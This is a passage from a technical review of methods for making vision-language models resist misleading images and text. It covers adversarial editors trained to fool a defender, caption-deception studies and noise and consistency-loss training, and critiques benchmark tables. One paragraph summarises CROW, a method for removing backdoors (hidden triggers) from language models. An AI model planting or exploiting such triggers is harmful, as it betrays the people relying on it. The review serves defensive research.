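| Edit | Lowest similarity score | Defender's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a canister beside the phone | 0.90 | right, twice | 1 |
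| Adds a lamp in the background | 0.95 | left | 0.2 |
| Paints over the bottle | 0.10 | irrelevant | 0 |

The similarity score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two image patches and equals 1 if they are identical. AOT computes it separately for each object the question names. If any score is below 0.3, the reward is zero. Otherwise the editor gets 1 if the defender is wrong on two consecutive attempts and 0.2 if not, so an edit that doesn't mislead the defender still earns more than an invalid one. The second attempt adds little, because the defender always picks its most likely answer here and will nearly always give the same one again.

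The average reward in the example is 0.4. The training method, Flow-GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with that average, so it makes the canister edit more likely and the other two edits less likely.

The updated editor then alters the pictures again, and the defender answers each question ten times, this time with random sampling. The canister picture enters the defender's training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers are right. This kind of reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between attempts, so the defender learns nothing from a question if all its answers are right or all are wrong. For a question with a success rate of *p*, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Ten answers make the filter fairly sharp. It keeps 89% of the examples with a true success rate of 50%, and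 7% of those with a rate of 10% or 90%.

Finally, the defender trains on the pictures that remain. A right answer earns 1 in the requested format and 0.8 in any other, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the defender learns to find the phone despite the canister, canisters earn the editor only 0.2 in the next round, and it has to find something else. Bao and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 300 new clean pictures for training the editor. (They describe the defender's pictures both as edits of those 300 and as edits of the whole clean collection, so the size of its training set is unclear.)

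The editor earns the most reward when the defender fails, but the filter discards the edits on which the defender nearly always fails. Discarding them is justified, because training on only the hardest examples gave 73.1% on the VStar test, less than training on clean pictures.

### Results by round

VStar and HRBench test the perception of small details and positions in large pictures, HRBench at two resolutions. HallusionBench and POPE test for hallucination. POPE's score is F1, which combines missed objects and false reports, and the others are percent correct:

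| Training | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | HallusionBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.01 | 64.12 | 64.88 | 67.51 | 77.12 |
| Clean pictures | 74.79 | 71.75 | 70.62 | 67.93 | 79.75 |
| Fixed set with distractions | 76.05 | 67.12 | 66.75 | 67.61 | 78.15 |
| AOT, round 1 | 75.63 | 71.38 | 69.38 | 67.82 | 80.07 |
| AOT, round 2 | 77.31 | 72.00 | 69.88 | 68.24 | 80.35 |
| AOT, round 3 | 80.25 | 72.38 | 71.50 | 69.19 | 80.00 |

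The effect of the edits is best judged against training on clean pictures, although Bao and colleagues emphasise the gains over the untrained model and over fixed datasets. Training on clean pictures accounts for 7.6 of the 8.3 points gained on HRBench-4K and 2.6 of the 2.9 gained on POPE. After the first round, AOT scored lower than training on clean pictures on both versions of HRBench. The edits clearly helped only on VStar, where they added 5.5 points, though they may also have helped on HallusionBench. VStar is also the source of the training photographs, and its percentages imply a test of 238 questions, so 5.5 points is 13 questions.

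The fixed set, which did best on VStar of the four tried, comes from other researchers and has different pictures and questions. Training on it gives worse results on HRBench than training on clean pictures, so staleness can't explain its weakness there. A direct test of staleness would freeze the editor after the first round and train the defender for two more rounds on its edits.

The results on other models are more impressive. Bao and colleagues took the pictures that the editor had made against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained four newer or unrelated models on them:

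| Model | VStar before | Clean pictures | Edited, round 3 | HRBench-4K before | Clean pictures | Edited, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.11 | 77.31 | 81.51 | 70.62 | 74.75 | 77.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.99 | 81.93 | 86.55 | 70.25 | 75.88 | 77.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.82 | 38.24 | 42.44 | 46.62 | 46.75 | 50.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.26 | 53.78 | 55.88 | 57.88 | 60.12 | 63.25 |

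Training on the edited pictures beat training on clean ones in all eight comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. This is the best evidence that models learn something from the edits. It also weakens part of the argument for AOT, since these models gained from edits made to fool a different model. On HRBench-4K, their gain over training on clean pictures was even larger than that of the model the editor was trained to fool.

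The ablations, apparently run at the second round, had modest effects. Using every edited picture instead of the three-to-seven window lowered the score by 0.8 points on VStar, which is two questions, and by 1.3 points on HRBench-4K. Dropping the similarity check from the final selection did not change the VStar score and lowered the HRBench-4K score by 1.3 points. The editor's reward still included the check in that ablation.

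### Whether the old answer is still right

AOT trains the defender to give the original answer, which works only if the edit leaves that answer correct. The similarity check does little to ensure this. If an edit reduces an object's contrast to a fraction *k* of the original without changing its average brightness, SSIM is about 2*k*/(1 + *k*²). At one sixth of the contrast, SSIM is 0.32, so a barely visible bottle passes the check.

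Even a perfect match inside the boxes would not guarantee that the question still has one clear answer. Suppose the editor leaves the original phone and bottle untouched but paints a second bottle to the left of the phone. If the defender then says "right", the editor earns the full reward even though that answer may be correct. Bao and colleagues applied a rule against naming the objects when they built the first dataset, but the reward in the later rounds has no equivalent. The difficulty filter makes this worse because it selects questions whose answers split about evenly, as they often will when two answers are defensible. The editor's early training on pictures without duplicates may discourage such edits, but people would have to look at the pictures to find out how often they occur.

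In *VICO*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that editing an image with a general image generator can make a question about it ambiguous. They asked one such generator, Nano Banana, to alter a street scene in which a lamp stands to the left of a sculpture. The result had several lamps and several things resembling sculptures, so it was unclear which pair the question referred to.

VICO also trains an editor against a model that answers questions, although its purpose is better visual reasoning and not resistance to misleading links. It has stricter rules for keeping answers valid:

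- For computer-drawn scenes, the editor changes a list of the objects. A program redraws the picture and works out the new answer. If the question is how many red cubes there are and the edit turns one blue, the answer falls by one.
- For charts, the editor changes the data table where the answer is a single cell that the program can look up again. Otherwise it may change only the chart's appearance.
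- For photographs, the system outlines the objects and locks those that matter to the question. It rejects edits that add another object of a kind being counted or alter a relation the question asks about.

The first rule produces counterfactual edits with exact labels, which AOT cannot do. But the rule needs a complete description of the scene, and photographs don't come with one.

### Rewarding difficulty instead of failure

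VICO rewards its editor most when the other model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts. The reward is exp(−4(*p* − 0.5)²), where *p* is the share of correct answers in eight attempts, so it is 1 when half are correct and 0.37 when all or none are. The editor therefore has no incentive to make a question impossible, and it sometimes makes questions easier. On a set of photographs where the other model was initially right about 21% of the time, the edits raised the success rate, for example by removing a crowd and some traffic signs. This seems a better design than AOT's, because the reward is highest for the questions from which the other model can learn most.

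On ChartQA, a chart question-answering test, four rounds of training with adaptive edits raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 76.9% to 89.1%. Training on fixed sets of edited charts reached only 78.6% with the model's own edits, 80.1% with GPT-5's and 81.9% with Nano Banana's. Lu and colleagues conclude that repeated adaptation matters more than the quality of the generator. But reinforcement learning on unedited charts reached 83.8%, more than any of the fixed sets, so the fixed sets look like weak baselines. Comparing with unedited charts gives a fairer estimate of what the adaptive edits added, 5.3 points. More than half of the improvement needed no edits, as with AOT on HRBench.

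The adaptation also ran out quickly. The gains per round were 8.3, 2.3, 1.0 and 0.7 points, followed by a loss of 0.2. The share of edits with a success rate between 35% and 65% fell from 53% in the first round to 11% in the fifth. Lu and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best difficulty:

*p*\* = ½ + *ρ*(*p*₀ − ½)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate on unedited pictures, and *ρ* rises from 0 towards 1 as the model approaches its limit and stronger edits distort the pictures more. With *p*₀ = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.5, the best target is a 70% success rate, so the edits should become gentler. Instead they became harsher, and the average success rate on edited charts fell from 50% in the third round to 38% in the fifth, further from *p*₀, which was about 85% even at the start. A simpler explanation is that the editor made the charts too hard.

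### What an editor trained on spatial questions can find

AOT's first dataset contains only added objects, but the editor later learned other kinds of edits. It removed objects, replaced or recoloured them (a blue suitcase became red), and combined several changes. Sometimes it made pixel changes too small to see. The editor is rewarded for any error it causes, so its edits need not be meaningful, although most of the examples that Bao and colleagues show are meaningful.

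The range of questions stayed narrow, however. A question about where the phone is relative to the bottle assumes that both are present, so the editor is never rewarded for making the defender report an absent object, such as a fire hydrant suggested by a street scene. The defender did improve on other kinds of question. On VStar's questions about attributes such as colour, it scored 73.9% after three rounds, against 67.8% with clean pictures. That suggests better perception of detail, which is useful but is only weak evidence that the model has unlearned any particular pairing.

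Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, search for pictures that make a model report objects that aren't there. They run a new search for each picture instead of training an editor. For a photograph with no knife, the search adjusts the picture's CLIP embedding to raise the model's probability of answering "yes" to "Do you see a knife?" Penalties keep the embedding close to the original and away from CLIP's embedding of phrases like "a photo of a knife". A diffusion model generates a picture from the adjusted embedding, and an object detector discards any picture in which it finds a knife.

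This succeeded for 2,816 of 9,423 photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 66.5% of those pictures also misled GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on such pictures raised the model's POPE score from 88.7 to 93.2. Bao and colleagues report 77.1 for the same model before training, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. The training set also included generated pictures that do contain the object, so that the model couldn't succeed by answering "no" for every generated picture.

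People who reviewed the pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL judged the object absent in 86.3% of their responses. In about one response in seven they did not, even though a detector had already checked the pictures, and AOT's reward includes no such detector. Some of the cues also work more by looking like the object than by exploiting a learned pairing. In one picture, the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a knife, which could confuse even a model that has not learned to expect knives near fruit.

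### Misleading text

AOT never changes the text, so it cannot create the false sentence about a vase from the teapot example. It also cannot attach an irrelevant photograph to a written exam question. The editor could in principle paint a misleading word into a picture. Like adding noise to the embeddings, editing images cannot correct a model's habit of answering from the question alone, because every edit keeps the original answer.

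*Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to write misleading captions by fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts. A caption succeeds if CLIP prefers it to the true one, such as "a bed is sitting on a baby" for a picture of a baby sitting on a bed. It must also stay close to the original wording, avoid tricks like simple negation and differ in meaning, which several language models check by judging whether the true caption implies the new one. Ahn and colleagues warn that a generator trained only for success keeps reusing a few words, such as "man" and "vintage", so they also select its training examples for variety. An image editor with a reward like AOT's could become repetitive in the same way.

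*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3.5-2B, as an editor, a judge and a repairer. The editor changes an object, attribute, number or relation in a true caption. The judge decides whether the altered caption fits the picture, the repairer tries to correct it, and the judge then assesses the repaired caption. The editor earns a reward if the judge accepts the altered caption or rejects the repaired one, minus a penalty for extensive edits.

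Their comparison isolates the effect of adaptation better than AOT's, because every version used the same 48,000 captioned pictures and the same training budget for the model. The average on four sets of tests was 83.2% before training, 85.0% with a fixed set of false captions, 85.1% with the judge frozen and 86.9% with the full method. Adaptation therefore added nearly two points over fixed examples, but training on labels from a larger model came within 0.6 points of the full method.

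The reward has a gap similar to AOT's. Changing "sofa" to "couch" leaves the caption true, so the judge rightly accepts it and the edit still earns a reward. The meaning check that Ahn and colleagues use would catch such edits. An independent audit by Huang and colleagues found a 23-point rise in the share of episodes with a real mismatch, a correct diagnosis and a faithful repair, so these edits do not seem to have become dominant.

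In both studies the task is to judge the caption, whereas in the teapot example the caption distracts from a question about the picture. *MoGround* (2026) covers the second case. A language model picks the wrong option most easily confused with the right one and writes a caption that supports it, and the multimodal model trains on the results. But the language model is only prompted, not rewarded for misleading the multimodal model. A caption writer trained with that reward would be the textual equivalent of AOT's editor, and its examples would be easier to keep valid, since a caption cannot change what the photograph shows.

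## Whether the protection extends to misleading inputs not used in training

In use, a model will encounter distractions that were not in its training data. The approaches described so far differ most in how the trained model should handle these distractions, because each teaches it something different about the input to disregard.

If training adds a hand-written false sentence before a question about a photograph and leaves the answer unchanged, a model may learn to ignore any text in that position. A new kind of distraction should then do little harm. But the model may instead learn to ignore only sentences like "The picture shows a vase", in which case a new kind of distraction should do about as much harm as it did before training. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well.

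Training with worst-case noise gives the model no wording to memorise and penalises dependence on the irrelevant modality, whatever that modality contains. The protection should therefore carry over to new distractions, although resistance to such small changes may not extend to a whole new sentence. Searching for the worst-case noise is justified only if it works better than random noise, since the search takes extra computing time.

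Training on counterfactual edits or on pictures from AOT's editor seems less likely to protect against misleading inputs not used in training. Neither method adds a caption to a question about a photograph or a picture to a text-only question, so any protection against such additions would have to come from better perception in general. Cai and colleagues did not include either method in their comparison of hand-designed alterations, noise and the consistency loss.

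In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that data augmentation or changes to the input text made text-only models more robust, while noise in the embeddings helped them generalise better to new data. If the same holds for models that combine images and text, hand-written alterations may protect better against distractions, while noise may help more with unfamiliar questions.

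### New distractions on familiar questions

Cai and colleagues tested two kinds of distraction that were not in the training data. They added snippets of scanned documents, which software had transcribed with errors, to questions about photographs, and attached unrelated screenshots of apps to written questions. The questions came from the same four datasets as the training questions.

The table compares the untrained models with models trained in three ways: with the hand-designed alterations alone, with those plus worst-case noise, and with the full method, which adds the consistency loss. Each cell gives percent accuracy without the new distraction, then with it. For written questions, the "without" condition uses an image of random pixels.

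| Model | Test | Untrained | Hand-designed | Plus noise | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Mini-ImageNet, scanned text | 92.0 → 81.4 | 98.5 → 95.7 | 98.7 → 97.5 | 98.4 → 97.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | OpenBookQA, screenshot | 50.9 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 74.4 | 76.8 → 76.2 | 79.0 → 77.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | MMLU, screenshot | 35.3 → 34.9 | 50.0 → 49.2 | 49.3 → 49.3 | 50.2 → 49.2 |
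| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mini-ImageNet, scanned text | 95.3 → 88.9 | 98.2 → 98.0 | 98.7 → 98.2 | 98.6 → 98.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenBookQA, screenshot | 62.4 → 50.2 | 78.6 → 78.0 | 81.7 → 81.3 | 81.8 → 81.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMLU, screenshot | 46.3 → 44.8 | 51.1 → 50.6 | 50.6 → 51.3 | 51.5 → 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mini-ImageNet, scanned text | 99.3 → 99.2 | 99.6 → 99.5 | 99.4 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OpenBookQA, screenshot | 85.9 → 69.3 | 90.2 → 85.8 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 90.9 → 90.7 |
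| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMLU, screenshot | 69.3 → 57.0 | 70.4 → 63.7 | 70.4 → 69.7 | 69.8 → 69.7 |

In these tests, hand-designed augmentation alone mostly generalised beyond the alterations used in training, although Cai and colleagues conclude that it often fails to. A screenshot lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on OpenBookQA by 12.2 points before training and by 0.6 after hand-designed training. On Caltech-101 with scanned text, which is not in the table, all three models scored at least 98.0% after hand-designed training. The drop that remained after this training exceeded one point in only three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

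Two of those three are Qwen2.5-VL-7B with screenshots, and they are the best evidence that adding noise helps. Hand-designed training still left drops of 4.4 points on OpenBookQA and 6.7 on MMLU. Adding noise cut them to 0.2 and 0.7. Accuracy rose by 5.7 and 6.0 points, or about 57 questions out of 1,000 and 330 out of 5,469, far more than luck in the choice of questions would produce.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B may differ from the other two models because it is much better at reading text in images. It scores 81.4% on TextVQA, which tests this ability, compared with 49.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 19.7% for InstructBLIP-7B. The hand-designed alterations used ordinary photographs and blank canvases, whereas an app screenshot is full of text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may therefore have learned to ignore irrelevant scenes but not irrelevant text in an image. The other two models perhaps process a screenshot much like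 any other picture. If so, noise helped most where the new distraction really was new to the model.

Elsewhere the noise made little difference. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA with screenshots by 3.3 points, but it raised accuracy with random pixels by almost as much, so most of that gain came from better question-answering. With scanned text on photographs, it added 1.8 points for InstructBLIP-7B on Mini-ImageNet and no more than 0.4 in the other five cases. Adding the consistency loss as well had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 0.8 points on OpenBookQA with screenshots, and InstructBLIP-7B gained 1.6.

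Differences that small mean little. Cai and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.1 points over repeated runs, but 0.1 points on OpenBookQA is one question out of 1,000. Separately trained models would hardly ever agree that closely, so the runs were probably repeated tests of one trained model. The standard deviation therefore leaves out the variation between training runs. It also leaves out the sampling error from using 1,000 questions, which is about one point at 90% accuracy.

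### How new the new distractions are

Scanned text and screenshots are also fairly close to the training data, which already included irrelevant sentences before photograph questions and irrelevant pictures beside written questions. Both new distractions are irrelevant but don't contradict the right answer, and contradictions hurt untrained models by far the most. On Mini-ImageNet, scanned text lowered the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 6.4 points, while misleading descriptions lowered it by 51.8.

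It is hard to say what counts as a new type of misleading input. Wang and colleagues' work on irrelevant sentences shows that introducing the same sentence as a possible caption can multiply its effect. They also found that Wikipedia sentences had broadly the same effect when their words were shuffled, and that captions written for photographs interfered more strongly. A designer could therefore train against encyclopaedia sentences, test on scanned forms and report success on an unseen perturbation, while a misplaced photo caption still misleads the model. Cai and colleagues did not vary how they introduced their added text, so their results do not cover that kind of change.

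Robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares models given extra training in reasoning with the models they came from. The two mostly did about equally well on degraded pictures, but the reasoning models often did worse when a clear but irrelevant object had been edited into the picture. Small noise in the embeddings seems closer to a degraded picture than to an irrelevant object, which is a reason to test noise-trained models on meaningful distractions.

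### Familiar distractions on new questions

The second set of tests changed the questions. Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions. Cai and colleagues used neither in training. Most of the distractions here are of familiar types, and scanned text and screenshots are again the new ones. Accuracy in percent:

| Model and training | Food-101, no added text | Unrelated text | Misleading text | Scanned text | ARC, random pixels | Unrelated photograph | Screenshot |
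|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 90.2 | 86.3 | 31.0 | 83.6 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| Hand-designed | 91.3 | 86.5 | 40.2 | 83.5 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 53.8 |
| Full method | 92.1 | 89.7 | 69.0 | 89.5 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, untrained | 67.9 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 48.0 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| Hand-designed | 55.5 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 30.7 |
| Full method | 95.6 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 88.1 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 57.0 |
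| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 97.1 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 79.6 |
| Hand-designed | 97.1 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| Full method | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 82.6 |

After hand-designed training, LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled 98.1% of the Mini-ImageNet photographs correctly under misleading descriptions. On Food-101, with the same kind of description, it scored 40.2%, only nine points more than the untrained model. Its scores with unrelated and scanned text barely changed. Hand-designed training therefore protected the model against new distractions on familiar questions, but hardly helped on new questions, even when the distractions were familiar. The model had evidently not learned a general rule to ignore added text.

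The margin formula that Wang and colleagues fitted, *a·m* + *b*, suggests two ways the model may have learned to resist misleading text. Here *m* is the right option's lead in log-probability over a wrong one without the added text, and the right option stays ahead only if the result is positive. For example, if a misleading description had *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −2 (invented numbers), an answer with a margin of 3 would end up at −0.5 and flip, while one with a margin of 8 would end up at 2 and survive. Training could move *a* towards 1 and *b* towards 0, which would help on every photograph. Or it could leave both unchanged and only make the model much surer about the object classes in its training data. The model would then pass tests on those classes, such as teapots and violins, but fail on others, such as lasagne.

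This is a guess. Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to irrelevant text, not false text, although it also described multiple-choice answers fairly well, with the fitted line explaining 73% to 94% of the variation. The guess would be easy to check by fitting *a* and *b* on Food-101 before and after training.

Deng and colleagues' results suggest that hand-written examples can do better than this. Their training pictures showed only everyday scenes, yet the training also greatly raised accuracy on scanned documents with corrupted text. Their questions were much more varied than "Which object does the picture show?", and some of the added texts were true, so the model could not succeed just by being confident about a fixed set of objects. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the narrowness of Cai and colleagues' photograph questions may explain their weaker results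 as much as hand design does.

The full method did much better on Food-101. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under misleading text rose to 69.0%. Better recognition can't explain the gain, because the model's accuracy without added text hardly changed. Misleading text still lowers its accuracy by 23 points, compared with 59 before training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method eliminated the 3.8-point drop, while hand-designed training reduced it by less than one point.

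The ARC-Challenge results are less favourable. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 8.8 points over hand-designed training with a screenshot attached, but it also gained 7.1 points with random pixels. Most of the improvement was therefore in answering science questions rather than in resisting screenshots. This fits Altinisik and colleagues' finding that embedding noise helps generalisation. Compared with the untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained three points with screenshots but lost 1.5 with random pixels and one with an unrelated photograph. Hand-designed training alone also lowered its scores by up to a point on every ARC test except the one with screenshots.

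InstructBLIP-7B's figures are the most dramatic, but they are the weakest evidence about misleading links until someone reads the model's actual answers. Hand-designed training lowered its accuracy on plain Food-101 photographs from 67.9% to 55.5%, and the full method raised it to 95.6%. That test contains no distractions, so the 40-point difference can't come from resisting them. After hand-designed training, the model also got 75.0% on OpenBookQA but 27.3% on ARC-Challenge, hardly better than guessing among four options. Both consist of school science questions, so a model that had learned to answer the first would normally get well above chance on the second. Perhaps it failed to give its answers in the required form on unfamiliar datasets, and the full method happened to fix that.

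### Which ingredient does the work

The full method adds the noise and the consistency loss to the hand-designed alterations, and Cai and colleagues tested the two only together on Food-101 and ARC-Challenge. The 29-point gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B under misleading text could therefore come from either one, although they credit adversarial training with the improvement on new datasets.

They did test the ingredients separately on familiar alterations. Most models are too good at those tests for the comparison to be useful. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores between 98.1% and 99.0% on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions under every variant that includes the hand-designed alterations. Only the two InstructBLIP models show large differences (percent correct with misleading descriptions):

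| Training | 7B, Mini-ImageNet | 7B, Caltech-101 | 13B, Mini-ImageNet | 13B, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 17.5 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.3 | 23.1 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Hand-designed | 38.2 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Hand-designed, KL consistency loss | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| Hand-designed, JS consistency loss | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Hand-designed, random noise | 72.5 | 82.2 | 87.0 | 94.4 |
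| Hand-designed, worst-case noise | 32.2 or 72.2 | 49.2 or 85.2 | 80.9 | 99.1 |
| Full method | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 |

(For the 7-billion-parameter model with worst-case noise, Cai and colleagues give different figures in different tables.)

The consistency loss helps the most by far. Either form of it brings both models close to 100% without any noise, and the full method does no better. Random noise also helps a lot. For the larger model, it beats worst-case noise on Mini-ImageNet, 87.0% to 80.9%, but worst-case noise does better on Caltech-101. These results suggest that the search for the worst direction is not the important part.

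Worst-case noise looks better on written questions. With an unrelated photograph attached to OpenBookQA questions, it beat random noise for five of the six models, by up to 4.3 points. But the KL loss without noise did at least as well as worst-case noise for five of the six. So on familiar alterations, there is little reason to search for worst-case noise if one already has the paired samples that the KL loss needs.

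The comparison with random noise is also flawed because the two kinds of noise differ in size. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, while the worst-case noise for LLaVA-1.5-7B can't change any number by more than 0.001. If the InstructBLIP models used a similar limit, the random noise was typically about fifty times larger than the worst-case noise.

The example of a text with 409,600 numbers, each with a gradient of size 0.001, shows what that does. The worst noise within the limit raises the loss by 0.41. Random noise changes the loss by a typical amount of

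0.05 × 0.001 × √409,600 = 0.032,

and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it. To a first approximation, random noise is therefore much less damaging even at fifty times the size. However, it takes the model much further from the original text, perhaps far enough to blur the words, and training on blurred text could well teach a model to rely on the picture. A fair test of the search would use random noise within the same limit of 0.001. By the same formula, that would change the loss by less than 0.001, so it would presumably do almost nothing, and any benefit from worst-case noise would then clearly come from its direction.

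Adversarial noise may still help, because it did in research on another problem. *CROW* (2024) describes a way to remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) from text-only models. The method trains the model to keep its internal representations consistent from layer to layer. In one test on Llama-2-7B, the trigger still worked 13.33% of the time after training with the consistency loss alone, and 0.50% of the time when training also included adversarial noise.

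The two results are compatible. A consistency loss can only correct a fault that shows up in its training pairs. Cai and colleagues' hand-written sentences already bring out the fault, so the loss can correct it. Someone removing a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so they need noise to disturb the model and bring out the fault. An unseen distraction is more like the unknown trigger, which would explain why noise added nearly six points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with screenshots but almost nothing on the alterations it had trained on. Cai and colleagues did not run the consistency loss without noise on screenshots and Food-101, which would settle the question.

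### Errors in the tables and missing runs

The reported figures for InstructBLIP-7B conflict on whether adding worst-case noise to hand-designed alterations helps. In the detailed results, the model scores 32.2% on Mini-ImageNet and 49.2% on Caltech-101, which is worse than with hand-designed alterations alone. In the summary, it scores 72.2% and 85.2%, which would be a large improvement. Even these higher scores only roughly match those for random noise, which are 72.5% and 82.2%.

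Another error affects the larger InstructBLIP model. In the tables that compare kinds of training, the row for the untrained model repeats the figures for LLaVA-1.5-13B, including 73.0% on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions. The survey of untrained models gives 50.9%, the figure used above. A later version of the paper, which added the tests on new distractions and datasets, still has the copied row. Whichever figure is right, the model's accuracy fell to 9.3% after training on hand-designed alterations. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 8.0%, so the ordinary picture questions are a more likely cause of the fall than the alterations.

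Strangely, the alterations didn't repair the damage from misleading descriptions. The model scored 9.3% with them and 98.2% with unrelated facts, though it had supposedly trained on both. A consistency loss with a weight of 0.01 seems too weak to make up the 89-point difference. The runs without that loss may have contained few misleading descriptions, in which case the table compares different training data as well as different losses.

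Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has two sets of figures. Before training, an unrelated photograph lowers its OpenBookQA score from 86.2% to 80.9% in the survey and from 85.9% to 77.5% in the training comparison. After training with random noise, its score with the photograph is 87.9% in the detailed table, but the summary gives 91.8% as its worst result. If the second figure is right, worst-case noise loses its largest advantage over random noise. These errors don't affect the main evidence here, which is the Food-101 results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the screenshot results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they make it unwise to rely on any single cell.

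The comparison also lacks two variants. No model was trained on noise without the hand-designed alterations, though the case for noise depends on that test. Testing LLaVA-1.5-7B on Food-101 after such training would help show whether noise can replace hand-written false captions or only supplement them. No model was trained on the added photograph and exam questions without altered copies, either. That training alone might be enough against screenshots, since a model that is more confident in its science answers should be harder to distract by any kind of input.

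### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated this comparison. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) studies a related problem in models that take video, audio and text. It describes fine-tuning that teaches a model to rely on the right modality when another is missing or conflicts with it, and reports gains on benchmarks inside and outside the training domain. These results support the idea that the benefits of such training can extend beyond the training domain, but they don't support any particular claim about noise.

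The closest independent evidence concerns the consistency loss. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took 9,052 multiple-choice questions that a model can answer from one picture and added up to five irrelevant pictures. They excluded pictures that could themselves support an answer. Averaged over three models, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one added picture and 13.3 with five. Adding five plain black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so most of the drop came from what the pictures showed.

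The models could often identify the relevant picture. With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so at least 81% of the time, and 99.4% of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes. But telling it which picture to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy it had lost. Removing the other pictures after it chose correctly fully restored its accuracy. Irrelevant input can evidently affect a model's answer even when the model can identify it as irrelevant.

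To find out how distractor images cause errors, Huynh and colleagues blocked attention in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with five distractors present. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the irrelevant pictures corrected 47% of the answers that the distractors had made wrong, and made 5% of the right answers wrong. Blocking attention between pictures instead corrected only 10% and made 57% of the right answers wrong. Much of the interference therefore seems to occur when the model's representation of the question picks up content from the irrelevant pictures.

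They then fine-tuned the model with a KL penalty on the difference between its answers with and without the extra pictures, without searching for worst-case noise. With five extra pictures, the share of questions the model answered correctly in every ordering of the options rose by 16 points on average. Accuracy with a single picture stayed about the same, so practice on the questions can't account for much of the gain. Attention from the question tokens to the irrelevant pictures also fell in the middle layers, although the penalty applied only to the answers.

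That last result gives some reason to expect protection beyond the training examples. If training weakens a pathway through which irrelevant pictures in general influence the model, it should also help against new kinds of pictures. Screenshots would be a good test because Qwen2.5-VL-7B remained the most vulnerable to them of the models trained with hand-designed alterations. The same attention measurements would show whether the pathway stays weak when the irrelevant picture is full of text.

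## Whether the training can strengthen the links it should remove

Augmentation that fails to generalise leaves a model about as easy to mislead as before, but augmentation could also make the model depend more on a misleading link. Worst-case noise might make a model rely on whichever features the noise damages least, a consistency loss might reinforce a wrong answer, and removing one misleading cue might lead the model to rely on another. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers and text-only models, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often this happens in multimodal models.

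### How noise can reward the wrong features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, make the argument with a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to predict a number. The core features determine that number, apart from random error. The other features, called spurious, correlate with the core features but add no information once those are known, so their best weights are zero when there is no noise.

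An adversary then adds noise of limited size to the features. An ℓ₁ limit caps the sum of the changes, an ℓ₂ limit caps the square root of the sum of their squares, and an ℓ∞ limit caps the largest single change. The worst noise within a radius *ε* adds *ε*·‖*θ*‖ to the size of each prediction error, where ‖*θ*‖ measures the size of the weights. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the error without noise, the average squared error becomes

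(1 − 2/π)·*σ*² + (√(2/π)·*σ* + *ε*·‖*θ*‖)²

Training therefore has to balance accurate predictions (a small *σ*) against small weights. ‖*θ*‖ measures the size of the weights, and its definition depends on the limit placed on the noise. It is the largest absolute weight for ℓ₁ noise, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for ℓ₂ noise, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ noise.

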